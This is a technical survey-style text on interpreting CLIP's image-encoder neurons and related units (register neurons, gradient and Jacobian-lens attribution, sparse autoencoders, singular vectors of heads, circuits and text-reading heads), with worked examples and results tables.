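A description can pass all of these tests and still leave out much of what its neuron does. Besides passing through a single later head, a neuron's output can change where later heads attend, activate later neurons, or pass through several heads in a row. One neuron's effect can also depend on whether another is active. Gandelsman and colleagues leave attention changes and dependence between neurons to future work.

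### Changing where later heads attend

A neuron's output at a patch feeds into the key that later attention heads compute for that patch, and its output at the class token feeds into both the key and the query. The neuron can therefore change the heads' attention weights, which the second-order effect treats as fixed.

Suppose a head attends to two patches. It would add (1, 0), or "snow", to the embedding if all its attention were on patch 1, and (0, 1), or "sled", if it were all on patch 2. Without the neuron, the two attention scores are equal, so each patch gets a weight of 0.5 and the head adds (0.5, 0.5). The neuron is active at patch 1 and raises that patch's score by 2, so the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 and the head adds (0.88, 0.12). The neuron has moved the embedding by (0.38, −0.38), but its second-order effect is zero if the head's value-output matrix maps the neuron's output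 weights to zero.

A fixed list of words can't describe what this neuron does. If a neuron raises the score of token $i$ by a small amount $\delta$, the head's output changes by about

$$\delta\,a_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

Here $a_i$ is the token's attention weight, $u_i$ is what the head would copy from it at full weight, and $\bar u$ is the head's current output. The direction of the change therefore depends on what the picture shows at that patch. If patch 1 showed a dog, the same neuron would push the embedding toward "dog".

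### Register neurons

Some neurons in CLIP seem to act mainly in this way. In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens, usually in plain background, have far larger norms than the rest, and the class token attends to them strongly. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removed these outliers from OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image classifier DeiT-III by training the models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any part of the picture.

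Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 to a handful of neurons. The outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier patches. To find the earlier neurons that lead to these outliers, they averaged every neuron's activation over the outlier patches of many images and selected the ten with the highest averages in layers 0 to 5, which they call register neurons.

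The researchers then copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its other activations to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moved with it. Random neurons didn't have this effect, even when the researchers gave them the same high activations.

Setting the ten neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. The researchers then gave every attention head one extra key and one extra value, fixed at averages from 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent. The extra vectors are the same for every image, so the neurons' contribution to accuracy can't come from information about a particular image. The neurons seem to give the heads a place to direct attention that would otherwise go to ordinary patches.

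The second-order method would still produce a direction and a list of words for each of these neurons. The effect might be large, since both the activation and the attention are high at the outlier patches. It might also be small, because Jiang and colleagues cite a suggestion that OpenCLIP's value matrices remove most of what makes these tokens outliers. Either way, the words would not describe the neurons' role. Someone who describes only layers 8 to 10, where second-order effects are largest, would miss these neurons.

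Register neurons can also determine whether CLIP uses what a patch shows. Jiang and colleagues changed only about 0.02 per cent of the neurons in OpenAI's CLIP to move the outliers onto misleading words written on about 1,000 photographs. The share of photographs that CLIP misclassified as the written word fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the words instead reduced it to 7.6 per cent.

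Outlier tokens also make it harder to tell which part of a picture a neuron's effect comes from. They lose the details of their own patch and hold information about the whole picture. In DINOv2, a simple classifier trained on an outlier token reached 84.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 per cent for a token from the centre of the picture. If a later neuron is active at an outlier, its second-order effect may seem to come from a patch of sky when it concerns a bird in the middle of the picture.

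A register neuron is fairly easy to recognise because its activation map matches the map of token norms, and it is active on plain background in pictures that have nothing else in common. The norm that counts as an outlier differs between models. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2 per cent of norms in each model. Every model has a top 2 per cent, even if it has no outliers, so it's worth plotting the norms to check whether these tokens are outliers.

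### Switching heads off in GPT-2

Language models have neurons that control attention more selectively. When they have nothing to contribute, many heads in GPT-2 put nearly all their attention on the token that marks the start of the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that what the median head in GPT-2 Medium copies from this token is 19.4 times smaller than what it copies from other tokens, so attending to it almost switches the head off.

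A neuron can reduce a head's output by making the head attend more to the first token. To find neurons that do this, each neuron was scored by passing its output weights through a head's query matrix and taking the dot product with the first token's key. A neuron with a high score should increase attention to that token. In one test, a high-scoring layer 4 neuron's output was deleted from the input of one layer 5 head, with every other route left intact. The head then attended less to the first token, and its output grew.

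The same calculation would work as a quick screen for CLIP. For a neuron that is active at the patches, one would multiply its output weights by a head's key matrix and take the dot product with the class token's query on a given image. A neuron with high scores and a small second-order effect probably acts mainly on attention, so it would be better to study its effect on attention maps than to describe it in words.

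Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that acts through layer normalisation. Neuron 945 in GPT-2 Medium's last layer has large output weights but hardly favours any word over another. It makes the final vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number. This moves the scores of all words closer together and makes the model's prediction less certain. In CLIP, the final scale cancels out of the cosine, but each token also has its own scale before every attention block. A neuron that makes a patch token much longer therefore shrinks everything else that later heads copy from that token. The second-order effect also does not count this shrinking, because it treats the scales as constants.

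### Later neurons and chains of heads

Many routes from a neuron to the embedding pass through more than one later component. A layer 9 neuron in ViT-B-32 has 24 routes through a single attention head. It also has 144 routes through two heads, in which one of the 12 heads in layer 10 copies the neuron's output to another token and one of the 12 heads in layer 11 copies it from there to the class token. A layer 0 neuron has 132 single-head routes and 7,920 two-head routes. Most of the two-head routes may carry very little, but their number suggests that the second-order effect misses more for early neurons than for late ones.

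Register neurons provide evidence that a neuron's effects through later neurons matter. When Jiang and colleagues changed neurons in layer 5 or earlier, the activations of the outlier-forming neurons in layer 6 also changed, so the early neurons act at least partly by activating later ones. A description of a layer 3 register neuron's second-order effect would leave this out, even if it correctly described what single attention heads carry.

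Comparing the ablation effect with the second-order effect shows that the second-order effect misses part of a neuron's contribution, but not which paths through the network carry that part. To separate the paths, one can replace the neuron's activations with their averages and rerun the network several times on the same image, each time letting more of the network respond to the change.

| What can respond to the change | What the additional change in the embedding measures |
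|---|---|
| Only the residual stream and what heads copy at their old attention weights | The direct effect, single heads and chains of heads |
| Later neurons as well | Routes through later neurons |
| Normalisation scales as well | Changes in the length of tokens |
| Attention weights as well | Changes in where heads attend |

In the first run the network is linear, so subtracting the direct and single-head parts leaves exactly what passes through chains of heads. Those two parts must be computed from the change in the neuron's activations and this image's attention weights. Subtracting the neuron's average second-order effect would give a different result, because that average also includes other images' attention. The last run gives the full ablation effect. The shares depend somewhat on the order of the runs, since a later neuron may respond only after the attention has changed.

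### When neurons depend on each other

Second-order effects are additive by definition, so the effect of two neurons together is always the sum of their separate effects. The method therefore can't detect any dependence between neurons.

Gandelsman and colleagues generated pictures of birds intended to make CLIP mistake them for frogs. They suggest that a neuron that writes toward "dog" may not be activated if another neuron writes toward "frog" at the same time, which would make the attack less effective. They don't measure how often this happens. Neurons in the same layer compute their activations in parallel, so the two neurons would have to be in different layers for this to happen.

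Measurements from language models suggest that such dependence is real but moderate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models then ranked the intermediate answer above the right one for 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

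Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and compared each subset's effect with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The effect is the change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

| Model | Fit of the additive model (R²) | Subset's effect relative to the sum | Pairs that clearly interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
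| Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

An additive model predicts well which subsets of neurons have large effects, but joint effects are typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of the individual effects. This is consistent with the small number of interacting pairs, because Yavuz counted a pair only if its interaction was at least 5 per cent of the group's full effect. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so an average interaction of less than 0.4 per cent of the full effect per pair is enough to put the group's effect 20 per cent below the sum.

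The neurons in a group could also replace one another. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the model's answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the right answer's initial lead was small. So even when neurons' effects on the score are nearly additive, whether one neuron changes the answer can depend heavily on the others.

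These results may not carry over to CLIP. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token, and chose neurons partly for their strong individual effects, which leaves out neurons that matter only in combination. Kousar and Zia found the opposite pattern in MambaVision, where removing many blocks together caused a loss several times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Adding up the second-order effects of 100 neurons may therefore mispredict their joint effect, so it is worth ablating all 100 together to compare.

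A separate experiment by Yavuz shows why such a test needs the right control. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the score gap by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, so they supported the answer without carrying information about which city it was. In CLIP, replacing a neuron's activations with those from an unrelated picture would help distinguish a neuron that carries content from one that contributes nearly the same thing to every picture.

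### Attributing a score with gradients

Gradients can cover all of these routes at once. The gradient of CLIP's score with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly and everything after it responds. Multiplying this rate by the activation gives an estimate of how much the score would fall if the activation were zero:

$$R\;=\;y-y\big|_{p=0}\;\approx\;p\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}$$

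Here $p$ is the activation and $y$ is the cosine between the image embedding and a caption. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to CLIP, but applied it to components from a sparse autoencoder rather than to MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions.

For a component that acts directly on the final class token, they worked out what the gradient measures. Write $e$ for the image embedding, $t$ for the caption's vector and $c$ for what the component contributes to $e$. If the learned offsets in the final normalisation are small, then

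$$p\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}\;\approx\;\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}\Big(\cos(c,t)-y\,\cos(c,e)\Big)$$

The term $\cos(c,t)$ is the logit lens score, which measures only how well the component's direction matches the caption. The gradient also includes a factor in front, which measures how large the contribution is on this image, and a subtracted term, which corrects for how a contribution can lengthen the embedding without turning it toward the caption.

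Suppose the embedding is (3, 4) and "snow" is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.6. A component that contributes (0.3, 0.4) has a positive dot product with "snow" and a logit lens score of 0.6. But it points the same way as the embedding, so removing it leaves the cosine at 0.6, and the formula correctly gives zero. For a component that contributes (0.5, 0), the formula gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.064, while removing it lowers the cosine by 0.070.

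The correction is also useful for second-order effects. With a neuron's second-order effect in place of $c$, it estimates how much that effect changes one image's cosine similarity with a caption, which is what matters for classification. The dot product alone can overstate the neuron's importance if its effect points in much the same direction as the whole embedding.

### Deletion and insertion tests

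Dreyer and colleagues checked whether the scores identify the components that matter. In a deletion test, they set the highest-scoring components to zero one at a time and recorded how fast the cosine with the correct class name fell. In an insertion test, they started with every component at zero and restored the highest-scoring ones first. They used 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes.

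The gradient scores did much better than the logit lens alone. In the deletion test, though, multiplying the logit lens score by the activation worked about as well as the gradient scores across the models tested. This simpler score often did worse in the insertion test, where few components are present at first and how they combine matters more. Most of the gain in deletion therefore seems to come from including the size of the contribution, while the correction term matters more for insertion.

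Averaging gradient scores can remove their advantage. When the researchers averaged them over random images instead of images of the class in question, the plain logit lens gave the best results. Gradient scores describe particular images, so an average is useful only if those images resemble the ones to be explained.

The main limit here is that Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to components of the class token after the last block, where no attention heads or neurons follow. Their results therefore don't show how well gradients capture the routes that the second-order effect leaves out. They note that the method can be used at any layer. For a neuron in the middle of the network, one would add up $p_i\,\partial y/\partial p_i$ over all tokens. A single backward pass gives these values for every neuron at once, for one image and one caption.

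Gradients are less accurate in the middle of the network because the outputs of attention and neurons don't change in proportion to their inputs. In the two-patch example, the neuron raised the weight on "snow" from 0.5 to 0.88, so its true effect was 0.38. At 0.88, the weight rises by only 0.105 per unit of score, so the gradient estimate for the neuron's contribution of 2 is 0.21. This estimate is too low because the weight is already close to its maximum. Integrated Gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. Dreyer and colleagues used ten points, which takes about ten times as much computation, and found that this method generally did best when they deleted many components.

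Self-repair can also make gradients misleading. If a later neuron opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, the gradient includes this opposition. But a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone doesn't respond to a slight change, so the gradient doesn't include it. A sensible compromise is to rank neurons by gradient and then ablate the top ones, as Yavuz did with 300 for each question.

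### The Jacobian lens

A gradient gives a separate answer for every image and caption, whereas a neuron's description should hold across images. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a method for language models that averages over many inputs. It starts from the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each number in the final state changes when each number in an intermediate state changes slightly. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over about 1,000 prompts:

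$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},k}}{\partial h_{l,j}}\right]$$

Here $h_{l,j}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $j$, and $h_{\text{final},k}$ is the final state at the same position or a later one. The average also covers all such pairs of positions. To read an intermediate state, one multiplies it by $J_l$ and applies the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix.

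In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens also gives meaningful words at earlier depths where the logit lens doesn't, although its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The words also correspond to something the model uses. When the model had chosen a sport without naming it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer, and swapping its vector for the "Rugby" vector made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word in the model's top five answers 88 per cent of the time.

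### Passing a neuron through the lens

A neuron always adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream, so the lens should work on those weights as well. This step is an inference from the formula. In a language model, one would multiply the neuron's output weights by $J_l$ and then by the matrix that scores the vocabulary, and read off the highest-scoring tokens. CLIP has no vocabulary to score, but its final state lies in the same space as captions. One could average the Jacobian of the image embedding over many images and compute

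$$g_n=\bar J_l\,w^{l,n},\qquad \bar J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial M_{\text{image}}(I)}{\partial z_i^{\,l}}\right]$$

For ViT-B-32, $\bar J_l$ is a 512-by-768 matrix, and $g_n$ is a direction in the joint embedding space that matching pursuit could describe in words. Patch tokens and the class token would need separate averages, because only the class token has a direct route to the output.

This direction would partly overlap with the second-order effect. Apart from normalisation, the Jacobian at a patch includes the single-head route $a_i\,P\,W_{VO}\,w$ for each later head. It also includes terms that the second-order effect omits, for chains of heads, later neurons, changes in scale and changes in attention. If $g_n$ and the neuron direction $r_n$ get similar descriptions, the omitted routes probably don't change the neuron's main theme. A large difference would be a reason to run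 the step-by-step comparison above.

But averaging across images can hide a neuron's effect on attention. A neuron that redirects attention pushes the embedding toward whatever is in the patch that gets more attention, which may be snow in one picture and a dog in the next. These pushes largely cancel in the average, so the neuron could look unimportant even though each image's Jacobian includes its effect. The 2026 study found that its results stayed much the same when it froze attention while computing the Jacobians. We would expect this if attention matters little, but also if its effects are large and cancel out.

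Rare concepts cause a similar problem because a CLIP neuron has a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images. An average over ordinary images therefore mostly describes how the network would respond to the neuron on images where it is nearly inactive. Averaging only over the neuron's strongest images, and giving more weight to the patches where it is active, would better describe how the network uses it.

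The study also gives a reason to expect unclear word lists for many neurons. The next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to directions that the lens links to words as to random directions, but it responded no more strongly to the output weights of typical neurons than to random directions. This suggests that most neurons don't write mainly in directions that later neurons respond to unusually strongly. But the result is a median for language models, and a few neurons, such as CLIP's register neurons, can still act strongly through later ones.

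In the table comparing the methods, "small changes" means that a method uses rates of change, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing a neuron entirely.

| Method | Routes it counts | What it holds fixed | Per image or on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Straight from the neuron to the output | All later layers and the final scale | Per image |
| Second-order effect | Through exactly one later head | Attention weights, scales and later neurons | Per image, then summarised as one direction |
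| Ablation effect | All routes | Nothing after the neuron | Per image |
| Gradient attribution, as Dreyer and colleagues applied it | From the final class token to the cosine, for small changes | The final step's rate of response | Per image and caption |
| Gradient attribution for an earlier neuron | All routes, for small changes | Every later layer's rate of response on that image | Per image and caption |
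| Jacobian lens | All routes, for small changes | One average response in place of all later layers | On average |

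## Neurons compared with other units of description

Every method so far describes individual neurons. But if CLIP stores more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron has to help store several of them, and an accurate description of a neuron will be a mixed list such as "yacht, cabriolet". Researchers have therefore tried describing other units in CLIP's image encoder, mainly learned features, directions inside attention heads, and circuits that link many small parts.

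### Why a neuron would mix concepts

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) consider superposition the likely reason many neurons in language models are hard to explain.

Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts. A yacht activates only neuron A and snow activates only neuron B, each with a strength of 1, while a cabriolet activates both with a strength of 0.7. Later layers can tell the three apart by the pattern across the two neurons. But someone who examines one neuron at a time will find that A responds to yachts and cabriolets, and B to snow and cabriolets. This encoding fails for a yacht in the snow, which activates both neurons equally and so resembles a cabriolet. Such pictures are rare, so storing the third concept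 causes few errors.

Superposition therefore predicts neurons that combine things rarely seen together. The neurons that write toward both ships and cars fit this prediction, if ships and cars count as unrelated. Other neurons in the same layer seem to have a single theme. For neuron 2137, Gandelsman and colleagues list "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" and "cosmopolitan", and three of its top four image descriptions are about a lime garnish, candies and a melting popsicle.

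### The case for neurons

Neurons are already part of CLIP's network, so finding them takes no training. The mix of concepts in a neuron can also reveal which concepts CLIP confuses. In the example, the lists "yacht, cabriolet" and "snow, cabriolet" suggest that CLIP might mistake a yacht in the snow for a car, which separate descriptions of "yacht" and "snow" would not show. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate pictures of dogs that CLIP classified as deer.

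Other neurons can cancel the unwanted part of a mixed neuron's contribution, so a mixed neuron doesn't always cause a confusion. Suppose one neuron adds (0.7, 0.7) along the "yacht" and "cabriolet" directions, and another neuron that is active on yachts adds (0.7, −0.7). The total is (1.4, 0), which has no "cabriolet" component, even though the description of the first neuron is correct. A mixed list is therefore only a reason to test CLIP on pictures that combine the concepts.

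### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. It rebuilds each vector $x$ from a few learned directions:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation, and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but only a few can be active at once, which favours directions that represent recurring patterns. In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would find three features, one each for yachts, snow and cabriolets.

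*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) scores units by how consistently each responds to one concept. The score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, measured with a separate vision model, DINOv2, and weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the unit. In a ViT-L-14, the best raw unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder's type and size. When people chose the more focused of two sets of pictures, their choice agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time.

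The gap is probably smaller for the neurons described in the earlier sections. The raw units in this comparison are single coordinates of the residual stream or of the final embedding, not MLP neurons. Pach and colleagues rescale each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 on most pictures, rescaling moves it to about 0.5 on those pictures. They then dominate its score, even if the pictures that activate it most strongly all show koalas. This would affect an MLP neuron that is close to zero on most pictures much less.

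The best feature's score is also a poor measure of a typical feature. The widest autoencoders had the best single features, but their scores over all features were lower than those of an autoencoder with only as many features as dimensions. Dreyer and colleagues found that most of the 17,455 features they examined in a ViT-L-14 had unexpectedly low clarity, meaning the pictures that most activated them were not very alike. Features with stronger activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75).

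Human raters still find features easier to interpret than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) rated 640 randomly chosen features and neurons per layer without knowing which were which, then repeated the test with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups favoured features in every layer.

### Steering with features and neurons

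In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how individual features of ViT-B-32 affect CLIP's output. They set one feature at a time to a very high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 passed the threshold for being steerable, and about 100 could move all the probability to a single concept.

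Joseph and colleagues also compared a quarter of the layer's features with a quarter of its neurons. The features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons to about 50. But the sample of features probably contained about 12,000 units, while the sample of neurons contained at most 768, a quarter of the 3,072 in an MLP layer. That is about one word for every 22 features and one for every 15 neurons or fewer. The team also found similar proportions of steerable units in both groups. The autoencoder reaches more concepts because it has more units, and a single feature is no more likely than a single neuron to be useful for steering.

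### How much of the picture a feature depends on

A feature labelled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or just to fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this difference information scope. To measure it, they take the five pictures that activate each feature most and crop each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch in both directions. The two crops share a grid of identical patches, but the positions and surroundings of those patches differ.

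They then measure the smallest total distance needed to turn one of the feature's activation maps into the other on the shared grid, and divide it by the grid's diagonal. In a ViT-B-16, the shared grid is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A feature that is active at a single patch scores 0 if its activation stays on the same content, and 3 / 18.4 = 0.16 if it moves three patches away.

Most features in three CLIP models had low scores, while separate clusters had high ones. Ro and colleagues removed one group at a time and tested classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They conclude that low-scoring features mainly carry fine spatial detail and high-scoring features carry information about the whole scene. One reason to expect this is that the high-norm outlier tokens, which hold information about the whole picture, also move when the crop shifts. However, a feature that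 is merely erratic would also get a high score.

The same test would work for neurons, because a neuron also has one activation per patch, and it would add information that a list of words leaves out. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) trains separate autoencoders on local and global vectors, along with a sparse matrix that approximates each global feature as a combination of a few local ones.

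### Known faults of autoencoders

*From Weights to Concepts* cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on similar datasets learned entirely different sets of features. Anyone who describes a feature therefore needs to check that it reappears in a second training run. Neurons don't need this check because they are fixed once CLIP is trained.

Narrower features can also absorb broader ones. If an autoencoder has one feature for dogs and another for corgis, it can use one fewer active feature on pictures of corgis by having the corgi feature also supply the "dog" part. The dog feature then seems to stand for all dogs but doesn't activate on corgis. Looking at its top pictures wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would all show dogs.

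Finally, the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the vector exactly. With 20 active features per picture, Pach and colleagues recovered 66.8 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Allowing 50 raised this to 74.9 per cent but made the features less focused, and allowing only one lowered it to 31.3 per cent. Other settings do better, and Kim and colleagues used only autoencoders that missed less than 15 per cent. The features don't describe the missing variation, though it may still affect CLIP's answer.

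### Singular vectors of attention heads

*From Weights to Concepts* avoids both training and images by working on the weights of attention heads. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits each head's value-output matrix into 64 parts by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,v_k\,u_k^{\top}$$

The head reads along the direction $u_k$, writes along $v_k$, and scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The study projects $v_k$ into the joint embedding space and uses its COMP algorithm to describe it in words. In a ViT-L-14, COMP describes one vector in layer 22 as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and one in layer 20 as "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos".

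Singular vectors give a finer description than a whole head does, and they don't depend on a choice of dataset. But they are always perpendicular to each other, even though concepts need not be. If two singular values are nearly equal, the individual vectors are close to arbitrary, because any rotation of the pair would fit the matrix almost as well.

Changing the singular values edits the model. On the Waterbirds test, the researchers used a language model to pick out the vectors whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, then set those vectors' singular values to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The worst group is the combination of bird and background that CLIP classifies least accurately.

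| What is set to zero | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular vectors about backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the vectors gives 2.6 points higher accuracy in the worst group than removing whole heads. However, Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9 per cent in 2023 by replacing whole heads with their averages instead of setting them to zero. How a unit is removed may therefore matter as much as its size.

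Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling the singular values to suit a task raised accuracy from 76.5 to 77.5 per cent on flowers, from 50.1 to 50.9 on textures and from 36.6 to 36.9 on aircraft. Another edit was meant to make CLIP return safe content even for unsafe queries. It raised the share of unsafe captions with the right safe picture in the top ten results from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent, and the corresponding share for unsafe pictures from 38.9 to 40.4. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3 per cent for captions and 62.3 for pictures.

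SITH doesn't show which neurons feed a singular vector, and the study leaves MLP layers to future work. The second-order formula can supply this link. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the fixed vector for a neuron and a later head is

$$P\,W_{VO}\,w^{l,n}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,\langle u_k,\,w^{l,n}\rangle\;P\,v_k$$

The factor $\sigma_k\langle u_k,w^{l,n}\rangle$ measures how strongly the neuron feeds vector $k$. Ranking a layer's neurons by this factor requires only the weights, and would show which neurons can feed the winter vector, for example. Whether they do so on a given picture depends on their activations and on the head's attention.

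### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that account for something the model does. Kim and colleagues built circuits for image classes by training an autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer. They worked backward from the class score, keeping the features in each layer with the strongest estimated effect on those already chosen. They then set everything outside the circuit to its median value and measured how much of the class score remained, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 100.

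Averaged over circuits of different sizes, CLIP's feature circuits scored 82.3 and its neuron circuits 32.4. Random feature circuits scored 27.0 and random neuron circuits 25.0, so choosing the neurons carefully barely helped. We would expect this if superposition spreads each concept over many neurons. But the neurons here again seem to be coordinates of the residual stream. One feature can change all the coordinates, so the comparison favours features when both circuits have the same number of units.

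Other studies use transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to reproduce a block's output from its input. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to trace how CLIP recognises abstract concepts in icons. An icon for "angry" may show fire and a face, for example. In the circuits the paper describes, colours and shapes dominate the early layers, and features for concrete objects come before the abstract concept. CLIP processes icons that contain the written word by a different route.

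### Finding the heads that read text

In their work on typographic attacks, Liu and colleagues show how small features can lead to a useful edit. They trained transcoders on the attention blocks in the last fifth of the layers, with a separate encoder for each head so that every feature belongs to one head. They then scored the features in two ways.

The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that activate a feature. Pictures that activate a text feature may have nothing in common except writing, so the score is low. For the text attribution score, the researchers add writing to a known place in pictures and calculate how much the feature would grow if the head attended more to the patches there. The two scores use different information, yet they were strongly negatively correlated in late layers, which supports the idea that both identify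 text features.

Liu and colleagues averaged each score over a head's features, selected the most extreme heads in each layer, and moved all of those heads' attention from the patches to the class token. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five CLIP models. Dyslexify is an earlier method that searches for such heads using labelled images and attention weights.

| Heads suppressed | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
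|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Chosen by Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The last three columns are tests with misleading text. Clarity needs no labels and gave by far the largest gain on one of the tests, but it also lost the most accuracy on ordinary images. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large reduced that loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but lowered accuracy on the attacked images by 2 to 6 points.

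The edit used the features only to choose the heads, then removed everything those heads copy from the patches. The result is good evidence that a few heads carry most of the misleading text, but weaker evidence that each feature has the right description, since errors in single features largely average out over a head.

### Putting a feature into the second-order formula

The second-order calculation doesn't require a neuron. It needs a fixed vector that something adds to each token and a number for how strongly it does so. An autoencoder feature has both, so its decoder vector can take the place of the neuron's output weights:

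$$\phi_j(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h,\,i} a_i^{l',h}(I)\,f_{i,j}(I)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,d_j$$

Here $f_{i,j}(I)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $i$, and $l$ is the layer whose output the autoencoder reconstructs. No published study appears to have computed this sum for autoencoder features in CLIP. The features that Dreyer and colleagues studied come after the last attention head, so their second-order effect is zero.

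In a related calculation, *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes the effect of one transcoder feature on another as an input-dependent activation multiplied by a fixed product of two vectors. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention and normalisation and follows a feature's decoder vector to later features or to the output. This second calculation includes paths through single heads and through chains of heads, so restricting it to single heads would closely approximate the second-order effect.

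The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so autoencoders trained on it at layers 8, 9 and 10 may all have features for snow that partly describe the same content. Adding up the effects of these features would count that content several times. A transcoder for one MLP block avoids this because it describes only what that block adds. With either method, the part that the features fail to reconstruct has its own second-order effect, which a study should report.

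A feature that responds to only one concept may still have a complicated effect on the output, because later heads carry its decoder vector in different directions, as they do for a neuron. Liu and Deng's results for two Gemma 2 language models also suggest caution, because only about a quarter of the features promoted or recognised a coherent group of words when judged by their decoder vectors. That share depends on thresholds the researchers set. For features that passed, predictions from the decoder vectors were reliable. In 88 to 100 per cent of cases, removing such a feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature did.

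### Choosing a unit

Features are usually the best choice for auditing a model's errors if a good autoencoder is available. Dreyer and colleagues combined features with gradient attribution and looked for those that contributed far more to a wrong answer than they normally do for that class. They found over 220 failure cases, including some involving ambiguous names like "crane" and compound names like "Egyptian cat".

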